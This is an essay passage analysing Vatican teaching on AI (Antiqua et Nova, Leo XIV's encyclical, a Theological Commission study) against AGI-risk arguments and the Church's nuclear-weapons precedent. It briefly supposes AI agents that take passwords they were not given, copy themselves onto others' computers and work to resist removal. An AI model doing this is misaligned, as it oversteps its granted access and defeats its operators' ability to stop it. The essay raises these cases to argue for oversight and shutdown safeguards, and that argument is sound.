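A newer criticism of Bostrom is based on biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". The paper therefore dismisses as highly unrealistic the well-known story of a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth and its people into paperclips. This argument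 is somewhat similar to what the Vatican departments say about embodied intelligence.

However, the premise is about organisms. If values come from having a body to keep alive, a system that never had one may well lack them. Bostrom himself expects evolved aliens to have familiar motives concerning food, injury and offspring, but says that an artificial mind need not share any of them. A machine that did have values might still have ones that are bad for those around it, as a fox's evolved values are bad for hens.

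Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, which leaves open how likely a machine with an alien goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the modest version, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be at all averse to power. The paper also reports a dissent by the philosopher Gallow, who accepts that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose but does not count the pursuit of power among them. If he is right, a capable machine with a strange goal might do much less harm than Bostrom fears. These arguments establish that a machine's lack of understanding is no protection against disaster, but not that disaster is probable.

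### What readers hear in the word "understand"

Levin accepts Leo's statement that AI systems do not understand what they produce, in the narrow theological sense that he thinks Leo probably intends. But he argues that most people use "understand" more broadly in everyday speech. If told that AI cannot understand, they are likely to infer that it cannot do the many dangerous things that require deep understanding in humans, such as designing a new virus. Levin fears that Leo may play down AI risks without meaning to, and hopes that he will clarify the terms in future.

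Levin has a similar worry about Leo's statement that an algorithm treats an error as a flaw to correct, whereas a person may change profoundly because of one. Levin can imagine senses in which this is true, but readers may take it to mean that AI cannot be creative, and then conclude that it could never change the world as creative people do.

Levin bases his view of how people use these words on his own experience, not on a survey, but an expert has made nearly the inference he fears. According to Russell, the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the machine might be well aware of what it was doing but would not treat the consequences as problems, because the people who set its goals had not accounted for them.

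Each of them is right about something. A machine that gets around people's objections must be able to predict them, and in that sense Brooks is correct that it has to understand people, though it does not have to care about their objections. Leo and the Vatican departments deny that machines have an inward grasp of things. A general reader may think they also deny that machines can be skilled at prediction, which is the ability that matters for safety.

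The departments' phrase about AI having only a "fraction" of the human mind's capacities could mislead in the same way. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Even so, chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. A machine could likewise lack nearly everything that makes a human mind rich and still be better than humans at the few things that determine who controls whom.

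Leo, quoting Francis, warns against handing sensitive decisions to automated systems that do not know compassion or forgiveness. In his commentary, Levin agrees that the hazard is real, but he distinguishes how a decision is made from its outcome. Whether an innocent defendant went free is a separate question from whether the jury was capable of compassion. He expects that AI may soon make decisions consistent with compassion more reliably than the average person, even if it feels none. That forecast may be too optimistic, but the distinction also applies to harm, because a machine incapable of hatred could still do what people do out of hatred, and its victims would be no better off.

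Leo could have prevented most of the misunderstanding by adding that a system may understand nothing, in his sense of the word, and still plan better than the people in charge of it.

### Why a person has to answer for the machine

A Catholic defender of these texts can reply that Levin expects them to serve a purpose they were not written for. The departments explain in paragraph 34 why they resist putting human and machine intelligence on one scale. If people define intelligence by output, they may come to value human beings by output too, and then an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person in pain will count for less. They insist that human dignity does not depend on skills or achievements. A person would have the same worth even if machines outclassed them at every task, and the more likely that prospect is, the more the teaching matters.

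The claim is also about responsibility. According to paragraph 39, only a human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. The departments infer in paragraph 44 that people must be able to identify who is responsible for what an AI system does. Leo reached the same conclusion in October 2026, when he called machines tools and opposed giving them legal personhood. Levin reads the encyclical, too, as requiring that a human remain morally and legally accountable for each action an AI system takes.

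A Catholic can argue from this for keeping control of AI. If a machine cannot answer for an act, some person has to. But it is unjust to hold a person answerable for something he could neither foresee nor stop. Whoever puts an AI system to work must therefore keep it within limits where people can roughly predict what it will do and can stop it if their prediction is wrong. The departments do not make the argument in this form, but it fits their request in paragraph 46 for algorithms that are secure, transparent and robust enough to handle inconsistencies.

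Denying personhood to machines also removes an obstacle to shutting them down. If an advanced system were a person, switching it off might be killing, and its owners would at least have to hear its case first. If it only functions, switching it off does it no wrong. An engineer who accepts the Catholic view could do so with a clear conscience, even if the system begged for its life. This is a considerable practical advantage for anyone whose main fear is loss of control, provided the view is true. If the view is false, the engineer would have done something terrible without knowing it.

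This reply is good because it shows that the functional claim is compatible with fearing loss of control, and even supports some of the measures that people with that fear want. It does less to answer Levin's complaint about how ordinary readers will understand the claim, and the word "tool" may add to the problem. A tool such as a hammer stays where its user leaves it, and the user knows how it works. Leo himself describes systems that grow and that their designers barely understand, which suggests something more like an animal bred for work.

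The argument from responsibility also assumes the control it is meant to protect. The departments concede that very deep neural networks make it difficult to understand how a system reached its solutions, and therefore harder to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. They propose better accountability at each stage of the decision, but for a system that could evade its overseers, the remedy would have to come earlier. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, has written that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight" (quoted in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*). The Catholic premises can support a stronger conclusion, that it would be wrong to switch on a system nobody could then stop, because nobody could fully answer for what it did.

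## The criticism of AGI hopes as idolatry and technical salvation

Some people want to build machines far more capable than themselves because they hope for great advances in medicine, wealth and knowledge, and perhaps a way to defeat death. The Vatican has answered these hopes mainly with theology. In the last part of *Antiqua et Nova* before its conclusion, the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education describe one kind of trust in AI as idolatry. In his encyclical, Leo XIV criticises the hope of transcending human nature by technical means. These are judgments about what people should hope for, but readers can easily mistake them for judgments about what machines will be able to do, and may then conclude that superintelligence is a fantasy.

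### Idols that speak

Paragraph 104 introduces AGI as "a hypothetical form of AI" that some scientists and futurists expect to bring "unimaginable advancements". The departments then make a separate point, that as society loses its connection with the transcendent (God or whatever else lies beyond the material world), some people look to AI for meaning or fulfilment. A footnote refers to the opening of Augustine's *Confessions*, where he tells God that the human heart is restless until it rests in him.

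The departments never claim that these two groups are the same people. An engineer who expects AGI to design better batteries may be a practising Catholic, and a lonely man who asks a chatbot what his life is for may never have heard of AGI. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to put something humans have made in God's place. That might describe the lonely man but not the engineer, who isn't worshipping anything even if the prediction about batteries is wrong.

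The departments cite three passages in Exodus for the biblical ban on idols, including the commandment against carved images and the story of the golden calf. They also quote Psalm 115, which mocks idols for having mouths that do not speak, eyes that do not see and ears that do not hear. In the psalm, this silence shows that the idols are not gods. The same test doesn't work on a chatbot, because it answers. The departments make a similar point when they write that AI may be even more seductive than traditional idols because it can "speak", or at least gives the illusion of doing so.

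*Antiqua et Nova* describes AI as only "a pale reflection of humanity" because human minds designed it, it learned from material that people produced, and it needs human labour to keep running. The document adds that AI makes mistakes and lacks many capabilities specific to human life. Paragraph 106 quotes the Book of Wisdom, in which the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he has life and it never had any. Paragraph 107 contrasts such an object with the human heart, where God waits for each person.

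At the end of paragraph 105, the departments conclude that people who worship the machine are worshipping themselves, because everything in it came from people, and that humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". Their footnote quotes a 1987 encyclical in which John Paul II wrote that the resources available to humanity easily turn against people and oppress them unless moral understanding guides their use. He included computer science among the benefits that do not by themselves free anyone from slavery.

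### The technocratic paradigm

The popes had been making similar complaints about technology for decades, and the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) collects many of them. Paul VI wrote that human beings are truly human only if they are masters of their own actions and "architects of their own progress". John Paul II observed that humanity seemed to be threatened by what it produces, above all by the work of the human intellect. Benedict XVI warned that development goes wrong when people think they can re-create themselves through the "wonders" of technology. He also held that technological progress answers a vocation from God, so he objected to what people ask of technology rather than to technology itself.

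Esparza (2026), in *Vatican warns against tech superhuman myth*, describes the study as "approved by Pope Leo XIV". That may make it sound weightier than it is, because the Commission only advises the Vatican's doctrinal office (Zeale, *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity*). According to the Commission's preliminary note, Leo gave his approval before the head of the doctrinal office authorised publication in February. The study came out on 4 March.

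The best-known version of this criticism is Pope Francis's critique of the "technocratic paradigm" in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. *Antiqua et Nova* summarises the paradigm in paragraph 54 as the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. It says that people who hold this belief often set aside dignity and fraternity for efficiency, "as if reality, goodness, and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power". Francis returned to the subject in *Laudate Deum* (2023), where he mentioned AI specifically.

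The technocratic paradigm is a habit of mind that doesn't require any religious feeling. A health minister who orders fifty thousand talking devices for lonely old people treats loneliness as a supply problem, but he doesn't worship the devices. An idolater would go further and expect a machine to tell him what his life means.

The International Theological Commission connects idolatry with the hope of technical salvation. It observes that religious seekers already trust search engines indiscriminately, and that some people even ask for virtual blessings and exorcisms. In paragraph 49, it warns that a "virtual God" could replace the living one and claim to "save" humanity through technological performance. Mares (2026) opened her news report on the Commission's study with this warning.

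### Transhumanism, posthumanism and their reply

*Antiqua et Nova* mentions hopes that AGI might lead to superintelligence or contribute to "super-longevity" (paragraph 9). Some people fear that such possibilities could eclipse the human person, it adds, while others welcome the change. Note 9 identifies the main positions as transhumanism and posthumanism. It objects that both rest on a negative view of the body, as an obstacle rather than part of who a person is, and holds that the body, too, shares in human dignity.

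The International Theological Commission distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism more sharply. Transhumanists keep human beings at the centre and want to improve them until they overcome ageing and even death, a goal the Commission calls naive and arrogant. Posthumanists, in the strict sense, doubt that any human form is worth preserving and want to blur the boundary between people and machines, which the Commission calls escapism.

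Some of its other objections are social. A movement that accepts people only if they "become more perfect" might treat everyone else as superfluous. Humanity might split into an enhanced class and a "primitive" one doomed to extinction, and the Commission asks who would have the power to decide such things. In this scenario, people could disappear even if no machine got out of control, because those in power no longer saw any reason to keep them.

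The Commission considers the desire to surpass oneself part of human nature and does not condemn it. It borrows Dante's word *transumanar* for passing beyond the human, and explains that Christians hope to do this through union with God, which they receive as a gift while remaining human. The hope of doing it through technology resembles the serpent's offer in Genesis that people could become like gods by their own act.

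Paragraph 60 gives the transhumanist reply but does not name or quote any transhumanist. According to the Commission, transhumanists often see religion as resigned and fatalistic. In this view, believers treat the present human condition as sacred, and they forbid useful experiments because they see biological life as a gift to treat with care.

This answer is partly unfair to these texts. The Commission warns against resigning ourselves to all of life's limitations, and the Vatican departments rejoice that technology has remedied countless evils. A Catholic could welcome a cure for Alzheimer's disease as warmly as anyone.

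The reply is stronger against the Commission's positive advice, which is vague. The Commission wants a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible". A researcher couldn't use that advice to decide whether a drug that kept people healthy to 130 would be good medicine or a rebellion against nature. A woman who wanted the drug could also object that she has no contempt for her body and wants more years in it. The charge of contempt better fits people who hope to leave their bodies and live on as software.

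Someone can also want technology to transform human life and still think that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone first. Nick Bostrom, whose arguments about the goals of intelligent machines worry many safety researchers, helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

### The encyclical's image of Babel

Leo XIV discusses these movements in Chapter Three of *Magnifica humanitas*. The chapter first covers the technocratic paradigm and the governance of AI, then turns to transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "Underlying narratives". Leo contrasts them with an "authentic 'more than human'", which people reach by grace. The chapter's final heading, "Two cities and two loves", recalls Augustine's claim that love of self had built one city and love of God another.

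The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development summarises the encyclical's argument as a choice. Humanity can make technology and progress the only principles of its civilisation, or it can put the dignity of the person at the centre and use technical progress as an instrument. Leo illustrates the choice with two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem.

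In Genesis, the people of Babel want to build a tower that reaches the heavens to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and they scatter. The Book of Nehemiah describes a humbler project, in which families and guilds each repair a section of Jerusalem's broken wall, some of them opposite their own houses. Both groups use the technology of their time, but they differ in their purposes and in how they work together.

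Babel suits AGI better than the silent idols of Psalm 115 do. The psalmist mocks idols because they can do nothing, whereas in Genesis God says that nothing the builders propose will now be impossible for them. A Catholic who calls the race to AGI a new Babel therefore has no reason to assume that its builders lack the skill to finish. The story is still an imperfect warning about loss of control, because the tower itself does not act.

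The choice between the person and technology is a better test of people's purposes than of the machines they build. Suppose a billionaire who wants to live for ever pays for a small research programme with excellent safeguards, while a charity that runs hospitals builds a far more powerful system to help the sick and connects it to everything before anyone has checked whether it can be shut down. The charity has created the greater danger, even though the billionaire's hope is vainer.

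A defender of the encyclical could answer that the charity has failed the test too. If people must be masters of their own actions, as Paul VI taught, then a system that nobody can correct does not keep the person at the centre, however kind its builders are. This is a reasonable extension of the principle, and it replaces a question about motives with one that engineers can investigate. But someone still has to examine the system itself, because reflection on human dignity cannot show whether it can be corrected.

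### Judging a hope and forecasting a capability

A believer in AGI might say that it will arrive within ten years, cure ageing and give his life a purpose. The charge of idolatry applies to the hope for purpose. A Catholic can reply that only God can satisfy that longing, and that someone who lived for a thousand years would feel it just as much. The other two claims are predictions about biology and technical progress, and they could be true even if his hope for purpose is idolatrous.

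An idol can be powerful. Jesus warned that nobody can serve both God and money, and people make an idol of money largely because it is so powerful. The same may be true of AI, and a more capable system would probably attract more worshippers.

Motives have some bearing on how far to trust a forecast. A man who longs to escape death may persuade himself that a machine to save him is nearly ready, so it is sensible to check his evidence more carefully. But a company may equally persuade itself that the product it sells is safe, and people who find the subject frightening may prefer to believe that nothing will come of it. A suspect motive is a good reason to examine the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

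The International Theological Commission makes technical forecasts, but they don't follow from its theology. In paragraph 38 it expects AGI to depend on future quantum processors, though the advanced AI systems of 2026 run on conventional chips and the usual definition of AGI doesn't require quantum ones. In paragraph 41 it calls AGI "still far off", but in the next sentence it leaves open whether AGI is a distant dream or an imminent innovation. If AGI arrived next year on conventional chips, the Commission would have been wrong about the hardware, but its argument about where people should look for salvation would be just as strong.

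### How the charge can make the danger look smaller

Even so, these texts could leave a reader less worried about AGI than the arguments justify. Paragraph 104 of *Antiqua et Nova* lists enthusiasts' hopes for AGI but no fears about it. The warning about human extinction comes three paragraphs earlier, in the discussion of weapons, so someone who read only the pages on idolatry would miss it.

The biblical language adds to this impression, because a "pale reflection" sounds feeble and the verse from Wisdom calls the idol dead. But things people make can be stronger than their makers, as a crane is, and lifeless things such as landslides can be dangerous. Worth is also different from power, since people can fear a hydrogen bomb without revering it. A reader might miss this distinction when the departments write that people must never ascribe "undue worth" to AI, and think it is already a mistake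 to credit a machine with the power to defeat humanity.

The International Theological Commission comes closer to discounting the danger itself. In paragraph 52 it mentions the fear that machines might evolve beyond control and dominate the planet, but in a discussion of films and novels. In paragraph 63 it admits that transhumanist prospects may seem remote and exaggerated, and worries that they act as "a sort of mass distraction" from humanity's most urgent problems. It objects to the drain on attention and money, and a dream of immortality can certainly be a distraction while children are hungry. But it would be a mistake to extend this complaint to research on loss of control, which protects the same children if the danger is real.

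Esparza's headline, with its "superhuman myth", shows how journalists can reinforce the impression that the Vatican doubts AGI will ever exist. Theologians may call a story a myth because it shapes how people see the world, whether or not its events ever happen, but most newspaper readers will take the word to mean that the story is untrue. One headline is weak evidence of what readers concluded, though some commentators do think the Vatican holds this view.

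In the note's conclusion, the departments write that the challenges of a technological society are "ultimately spiritual in nature", and quote the novelist Georges Bernanos, who thought that the danger lay less in the multiplication of machines than in people who desire only what machines can give. This is perceptive about modern life, but it could mislead as a guide to AI safety. It suggests that people who put their desires in order would be safe, although they could still make programming errors.

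### How the charge can support a warning

The same texts could also support a much darker reading. When the departments say that AI can speak, they refer in passing to Revelation 13:15. In that verse, a beast gives breath to an image so that it can speak and cause everyone who refuses to worship it to be killed. The departments don't discuss the killing, and it would be a mistake to read the verse as a prediction about computers. But it shows that the biblical tradition includes an idol that is dangerous because it can act.

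Just after the lines the departments quote, Psalm 115 includes a warning that those who make idols will become like them. In paragraph 38, the International Theological Commission describes a modern version of this. If people deliberately weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence, AGI could have consequences that escape their control. Some people then imagine asking AI to manage the problems it has created, until the process becomes irreversible.

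People could lose control of an AI system by continuing to trust it, even if it never rebels, and the language of idolatry fits this route to loss of control well. For example, a city might begin by letting an AI system balance its electricity supply. The system does this well, so the city doesn't replace its engineers when they retire. Years later, strange failures appear that only the system can diagnose, and the city gives it more authority to fix them. By then the council couldn't take back control even if it wanted to, because nobody left on its staff knows how to run the network.

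Criticism of false salvation can also help explain why people take reckless risks. About 60 million people die every year, and someone who believed that AGI would abolish death might count each year of delay as 60 million lives lost and accept a considerable chance of catastrophe to get there sooner. But with 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even by his own reckoning, a year's delay would save more expected lives than it lost if it reduced that risk by just one percentage point.

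The Catholic objection is to an earlier step in the argument, the value placed on endless life on earth. If such a life would not be salvation, it is worth less than he thinks, and there is less reason to risk everything for it. This would not persuade someone who thinks a very long life is the best thing anyone could have, but it might well persuade a Catholic investor or engineer who had half accepted the promise without examining it.

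The Commission also quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "not destructive of the future possibility" of authentically human life. It complains that some technology enthusiasts regard this principle as a useless and harmful restriction. Its criticism of transhumanism here includes a duty to protect humanity's future, which applies to a careless AI laboratory whether or not its staff share the transhumanist hope of living forever.

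The charge of idolatry is much less helpful when nobody trusts the machine. A shipping company might use an AI agent purely as office equipment. Its staff find the agent irritating and check its work, but it obtains passwords they never meant to give it and copies itself to computers they don't own. The staff have not ceded their judgment to the agent or placed false hope in it, so a warning against idolatry would not have helped them. They needed tighter limits on what the agent could access, and they needed to test those limits before deploying it.

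## Catholic teaching on nuclear annihilation as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are dangerous whether or not anyone worships them, and popes have mostly discussed what the weapons would do, how a war might start and whether anyone has a right to own them. This teaching dates back to the 1940s and is the Church's fullest on a technology that could end civilisation, so it is an obvious place to look for what the Church might one day teach about superintelligence.

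Scientists described the danger of nuclear weapons and the Church condemned their use, though the condemnation came well before the most careful scientific work. The Church tolerated keeping the weapons as a deterrent on certain conditions, but later withdrew that toleration.

### Condemning the use of nuclear weapons

John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris* (1963), his encyclical on peace, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that when one country arms, others feel they must keep up, and that once one country has atomic weapons, the rest think themselves justified in making their own. He called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for all sides to cut their stockpiles at the same time, with an effective system for checking on one another.

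He found it hard to believe that anyone would dare to start a nuclear war, but he thought "some chance and unforeseen circumstance" might start one. He also feared that continued nuclear tests alone could seriously endanger various forms of life. Neither danger depends on evil intentions, and the second comes from developing weapons rather than using them in war. These two remarks are the closest the encyclical comes to modern fears about losing control of AI.

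John XXIII also thought that ordinary diplomacy could no longer protect the world, because each ruler had too little authority to solve a worldwide problem, not because rulers were insincere. He concluded that the moral order demanded a global public authority, which nations would have to establish by consent.

The bishops at the Second Vatican Council took up the subject two years later in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), their constitution on the Church in the modern world. They still allowed governments to defend themselves when peaceful means had failed, as long as no sufficiently powerful international authority existed. But they observed that the great powers already had enough weapons to slaughter each other almost totally, and that such destruction goes far beyond legitimate defence. They gave this as their reason for evaluating war with "an entirely new attitude". They declared that any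 act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying entire cities, or large areas with their people, is a crime against God and humanity.

The word "aimed" limits this condemnation. An officer who destroys a city because his radar mistook a flock of geese for bombers may be culpable, but he did not set out to commit the crime the bishops described. The bishops also warned, however, that possessing these weapons can lead people through "a certain inexorable chain of events" to atrocious decisions.

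The council avoided a verdict on deterrence, the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. "Whatever be the facts about this method", the bishops wrote, the arms race is not a safe way to keep the peace. They called the arms race an utterly treacherous trap, and described the years without a nuclear war as an interlude that God had granted to find a better way to settle disputes. They wanted all sides to disarm at an equal pace, by agreement and with workable safeguards, and said explicitly that they were not calling for unilateral disarmament.

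### What the scientists added

In 1965 the bishops could see from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, without expert advice, that nuclear weapons destroy cities. By 1980 the debate was about whether a country could fight a nuclear war, treat its wounded and recover. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of about 70 scientists that advises the pope, took up this narrower question.

According to Physics Today, only a few members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences were Catholic. In the spring of 1980, its president, the Brazilian medical biologist Carlos Chagas, brought together about a dozen scientists at John Paul II's request to study the consequences of nuclear war and suggest what the pope might say and do. Fourteen specialists met at the Vatican in October 1981 and unanimously approved the main points of a statement. John Paul II (1981) sent the statement to the president of the UN General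 Assembly in *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*.

Most of the statement is about medicine. The scientists cited an official estimate that a one-megaton bomb over the centre of a city of two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. If the city had 18,000 hospital beds, no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, enough for one per cent of the injured. They then described a twenty-year-old man burned over most of his body in a car fire. A Boston hospital gave him 140 litres of plasma and 147 litres of red blood cells and operated on him six times, but he died on his thirty-third day there. Four hundred patients like him would have overwhelmed Boston's hospitals, even with all the buildings standing.

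The scientists therefore concluded that nuclear war, like any deadly disease doctors can't treat, has to be prevented. They wrote that many other biological and even geophysical effects were likely, but that they couldn't predict them with confidence. They claimed no expertise in security policy, but said they had a duty to speak up if leaders were basing their plans on mistaken medical assumptions.

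In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter", an effect the academy's group had not predicted. John Paul II later invited Sagan to discuss it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Scientists have argued ever since about how severe a nuclear winter would be, but its possibility shows that it would have been a mistake to be reassured by the gap in predictions that the academy's group had admitted in 1981.

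John Paul II also sent scientists to present the statement to Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Leonid Brezhnev. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who went to the White House, told Physics Today that the visit lasted about fifteen minutes and that Reagan didn't ask the visitors to sit down. Reagan agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important, but said that the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength and that it lacked that strength at the time.

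In September 1982 the academy assembled a much larger group. According to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders*, it included the presidents or representatives of 36 national science academies, and both American and Soviet scientists later explained the group's declaration. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) put the world's stockpile at some 50,000 weapons with the combined power of a million Hiroshima bombs, or about three tons of TNT for every person on earth. The scientists warned that such large and widely dispersed stockpiles made it more likely that someone would use the weapons by accident or miscalculation, and asked governments to take practical steps to prevent this.

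The Vatican was useful partly because it belonged to neither side. War on the Rocks describes the academy in the 1980s as a forum where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain could exchange ideas. Reagan sought the pope's support for a missile defence system, while the Soviet Union unsuccessfully lobbied the pope to condemn it publicly.

In *Letter of John Paul II to the Scientists*, written to a seminar at Erice in Sicily, John Paul II (1982) left the technical questions to the experts. He told them that they could gauge the effects of a nuclear war better than others, and could also see more easily that deterrence was neither a final goal nor a secure way to keep the peace. That claims more for scientists than the academy's group had claimed for itself, because someone can know what a bomb does to a city without knowing whether the threat of one will keep the Soviets out of West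 Germany.

### Tolerating deterrence, then rejecting it

The council's silence on deterrence left open how a government could justify aiming missiles at a city if destroying one is a crime. John Paul II (1982), in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, answered that "in current conditions" deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards progressive disarmament, though not as an end in itself. He called it a minimum, always exposed to a real danger of explosion. Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Cardinal Casaroli read the message at the UN in June before an almost empty press gallery.

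John Paul II thought the balance was unstable. He quoted Paul VI's explanation that each side seeks a margin of superiority for fear of ending up at a disadvantage, so the search for balance easily becomes a race. He therefore made his toleration of deterrence conditional on negotiations over arms cuts that would be balanced, simultaneous and under international control. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* calls this message the apex of the Church's conditional approval of deterrence.

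In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied the conditions to a government with thousands of warheads. The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditional moral acceptance". They ruled out attacking population centres with nuclear weapons, even in retaliation, and intending such an attack as part of a deterrence strategy. They saw no situation that could justify starting a nuclear war. They were also very sceptical that such a war could be kept limited, and placed the burden of proof on those who thought it could. They supported immediate, verifiable agreements between the superpowers to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems.

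The bishops separated principles from applications more clearly than most church documents do. They wrote that the principle of civilian immunity binds everyone, but that their opposition to the first use of nuclear weapons was a prudential judgment on which people of good will could differ. Fifteen years later, 75 U.S. Catholic bishops recalled that deterrence had been accepted only as an interim measure, on the condition that there were clear steps towards disarmament.

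The Vatican's position hardened in stages. When the Holy See joined the treaty against nuclear tests in 2001, it said that banning tests and the "further development" of nuclear weapons was closely linked with disarmament, according to Scoop's *Vatican Aide's U.N. Address on Disarmament*. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty that forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See signed and ratified it that September, on the day it opened for signature.

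The Vatican followed this with an international conference in November, which the Berkley Center's *Pacem in Terris and a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) discusses. Francis told the participants that both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their very possession deserved firm condemnation, partly because of the risk of accidental detonation. At Hiroshima in 2019 he said that using atomic energy for war is immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral". He repeated the sentence in a message for the sixtieth anniversary of *Pacem in Terris* (Vatican, 2023).

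Ujházi, a Hungarian researcher on military affairs, calls this a radical turn away from John Paul II, and the moral judgment itself does seem to have changed. A defender of continuity can answer that John Paul II's permission was always temporary and lapsed when the nuclear powers failed to disarm. That explains much of the change, but Francis's sentence at Hiroshima contains no conditions. A country that had cut its arsenal to ten warheads and was negotiating in good faith to scrap those would meet John Paul II's conditions but still fall under Francis's condemnation.

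None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the academy was still appealing to nations not to use the weapons (Watkins, *Holy See*, 2022). The nuclear precedent therefore shows how the Church reaches a judgment, but not that governments will act on it.

### Leo's two nuclear comparisons

In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI to both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. He said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. In "a similar sense", he said, people must now disarm AI by freeing it from the logics that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He added that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good.

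The Irish Times' *Pope Leo urges new rules to ‘disarm’ artificial intelligence* (2026) took Leo to mean that AI, like nuclear technology, can be used either for weapons or for civilian energy. Levin reads the line about energy as direct support for international efforts towards AGI safety and shared democratic governance. The newspaper's reading is closer to Leo's words, since he asked for public control but didn't mention AGI in the address. Levin himself notes that the encyclical never explicitly mentions AGI or catastrophic risk either.

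The two comparisons also lead to different policies. Governments disarm by taking warheads apart, but they try to keep nuclear power safe by licensing and inspecting reactors. The reactor better matches what Leo is asking, because he wants to change the purposes AI serves, which would leave the machines in place.

Reactors also offer a lesson he didn't draw, that a machine can be at the service of all and still escape its operators' control. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 had no wish to dominate or exclude anyone. They were carrying out a safety test at a plant that supplied civilians with electricity, and the reactor still exploded. Because of this risk, regulators require operators to show that they can shut a reactor down safely before they start it. That would be a good rule to copy for anyone who fears losing control of an AI system.

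### What scientists could establish about AI

The academy's scientists could draw on evidence from two destroyed cities and a well-tested theory. Given the size of a bomb and the height of the explosion, physicists can estimate how far away the blast will flatten houses. There is no accepted way to calculate the harm an AI system might do from its size. Experts disagree about whether a very capable machine would resist its operators, and there has been no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima to settle the question. Even developers are puzzled by how their models behave. Ahmed, in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI*, reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat beside the pope at the launch of the encyclical and called some behaviours inside modern models "mysterious, even unsettling".

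So if a Vatican panel on AI asked how many people a superintelligence would kill, its members would probably not agree unanimously the way the academy's scientists did in 1981. But those scientists never estimated how likely a nuclear war was, which was an important omission. Their most useful finding was that nobody could treat the victims.

A panel on AI could similarly ask whether anyone could remove a capable system that had copied itself to thousands of computers in twenty countries and was working to stay there, and how long that would take. Engineers can study parts of this now by running exercises on isolated networks and checking how quickly companies can trace and revoke a system's passwords. If they found that nobody could reliably recover control, the doctors' reasoning about untreatable diseases would apply, and people would have to rely on prevention. The finding wouldn't establish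 how probable such an escape was, but the 1981 statement was valuable despite the same gap.

The comparison therefore holds best on irreversibility, but it would need better evidence than the worries of unnamed researchers reported in the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova*. The academy's work gave John Paul II specific figures to present to governments, along with the names of the people who supported them.

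### Condemning uses of AI

Francis already condemned one use of AI, in machines that choose to kill. *Antiqua et Nova* calls the council's appeal for a new attitude toward war more urgent than ever. That appeal applies well to swarms of armed drones, which could kill civilians as indiscriminately as a bomb.

The precedent fits other kinds of AI less well, because the council asked for a new attitude towards war. A bank's AI system, trained to trade bonds, could pursue higher returns in a way that disrupts the payments three countries need to buy food. Thousands of civilians might die, as in a war, but nobody would have attacked them. The rule that protects civilians restricts whom a general may target, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who isn't targeting anyone.

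John XXIII's fear of war by chance and the scientists' warning about accident and miscalculation are closer to this case. But an accidental nuclear war would start with weapons built to destroy cities, while a similar accident with AI could start with a product for traders or travel agents, whose builders never thought they were handling a weapon.

### Why deterrence is a poor model for an AI race

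The race to develop AI looks similar to the nuclear arms race. Countries and companies fear falling behind, so each tries to get ahead, much as Paul VI described. Olah said at the launch that ambition, competition and financial pressure often influence developers. According to Catholic Review, Leo called for proactive peacebuilding to curb a "technological arms race" in the encyclical's final chapter.

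Someone might try to justify the race to build superintelligence the way John Paul II justified deterrence. An executive could say that she would rather nobody built it, but that a less careful rival will if her company doesn't do so first. On this argument, her company's work is a regrettable minimum "in current conditions".

The argument for nuclear deterrence applies poorly to superintelligence. A missile can deter an enemy while it stays in its silo, but a superintelligence can't earn money or win wars while it is switched off, so its owner will want to run it, and running it creates the danger of losing control. A rival's superintelligence wouldn't make the first one any safer, and might well be another machine that could escape control.

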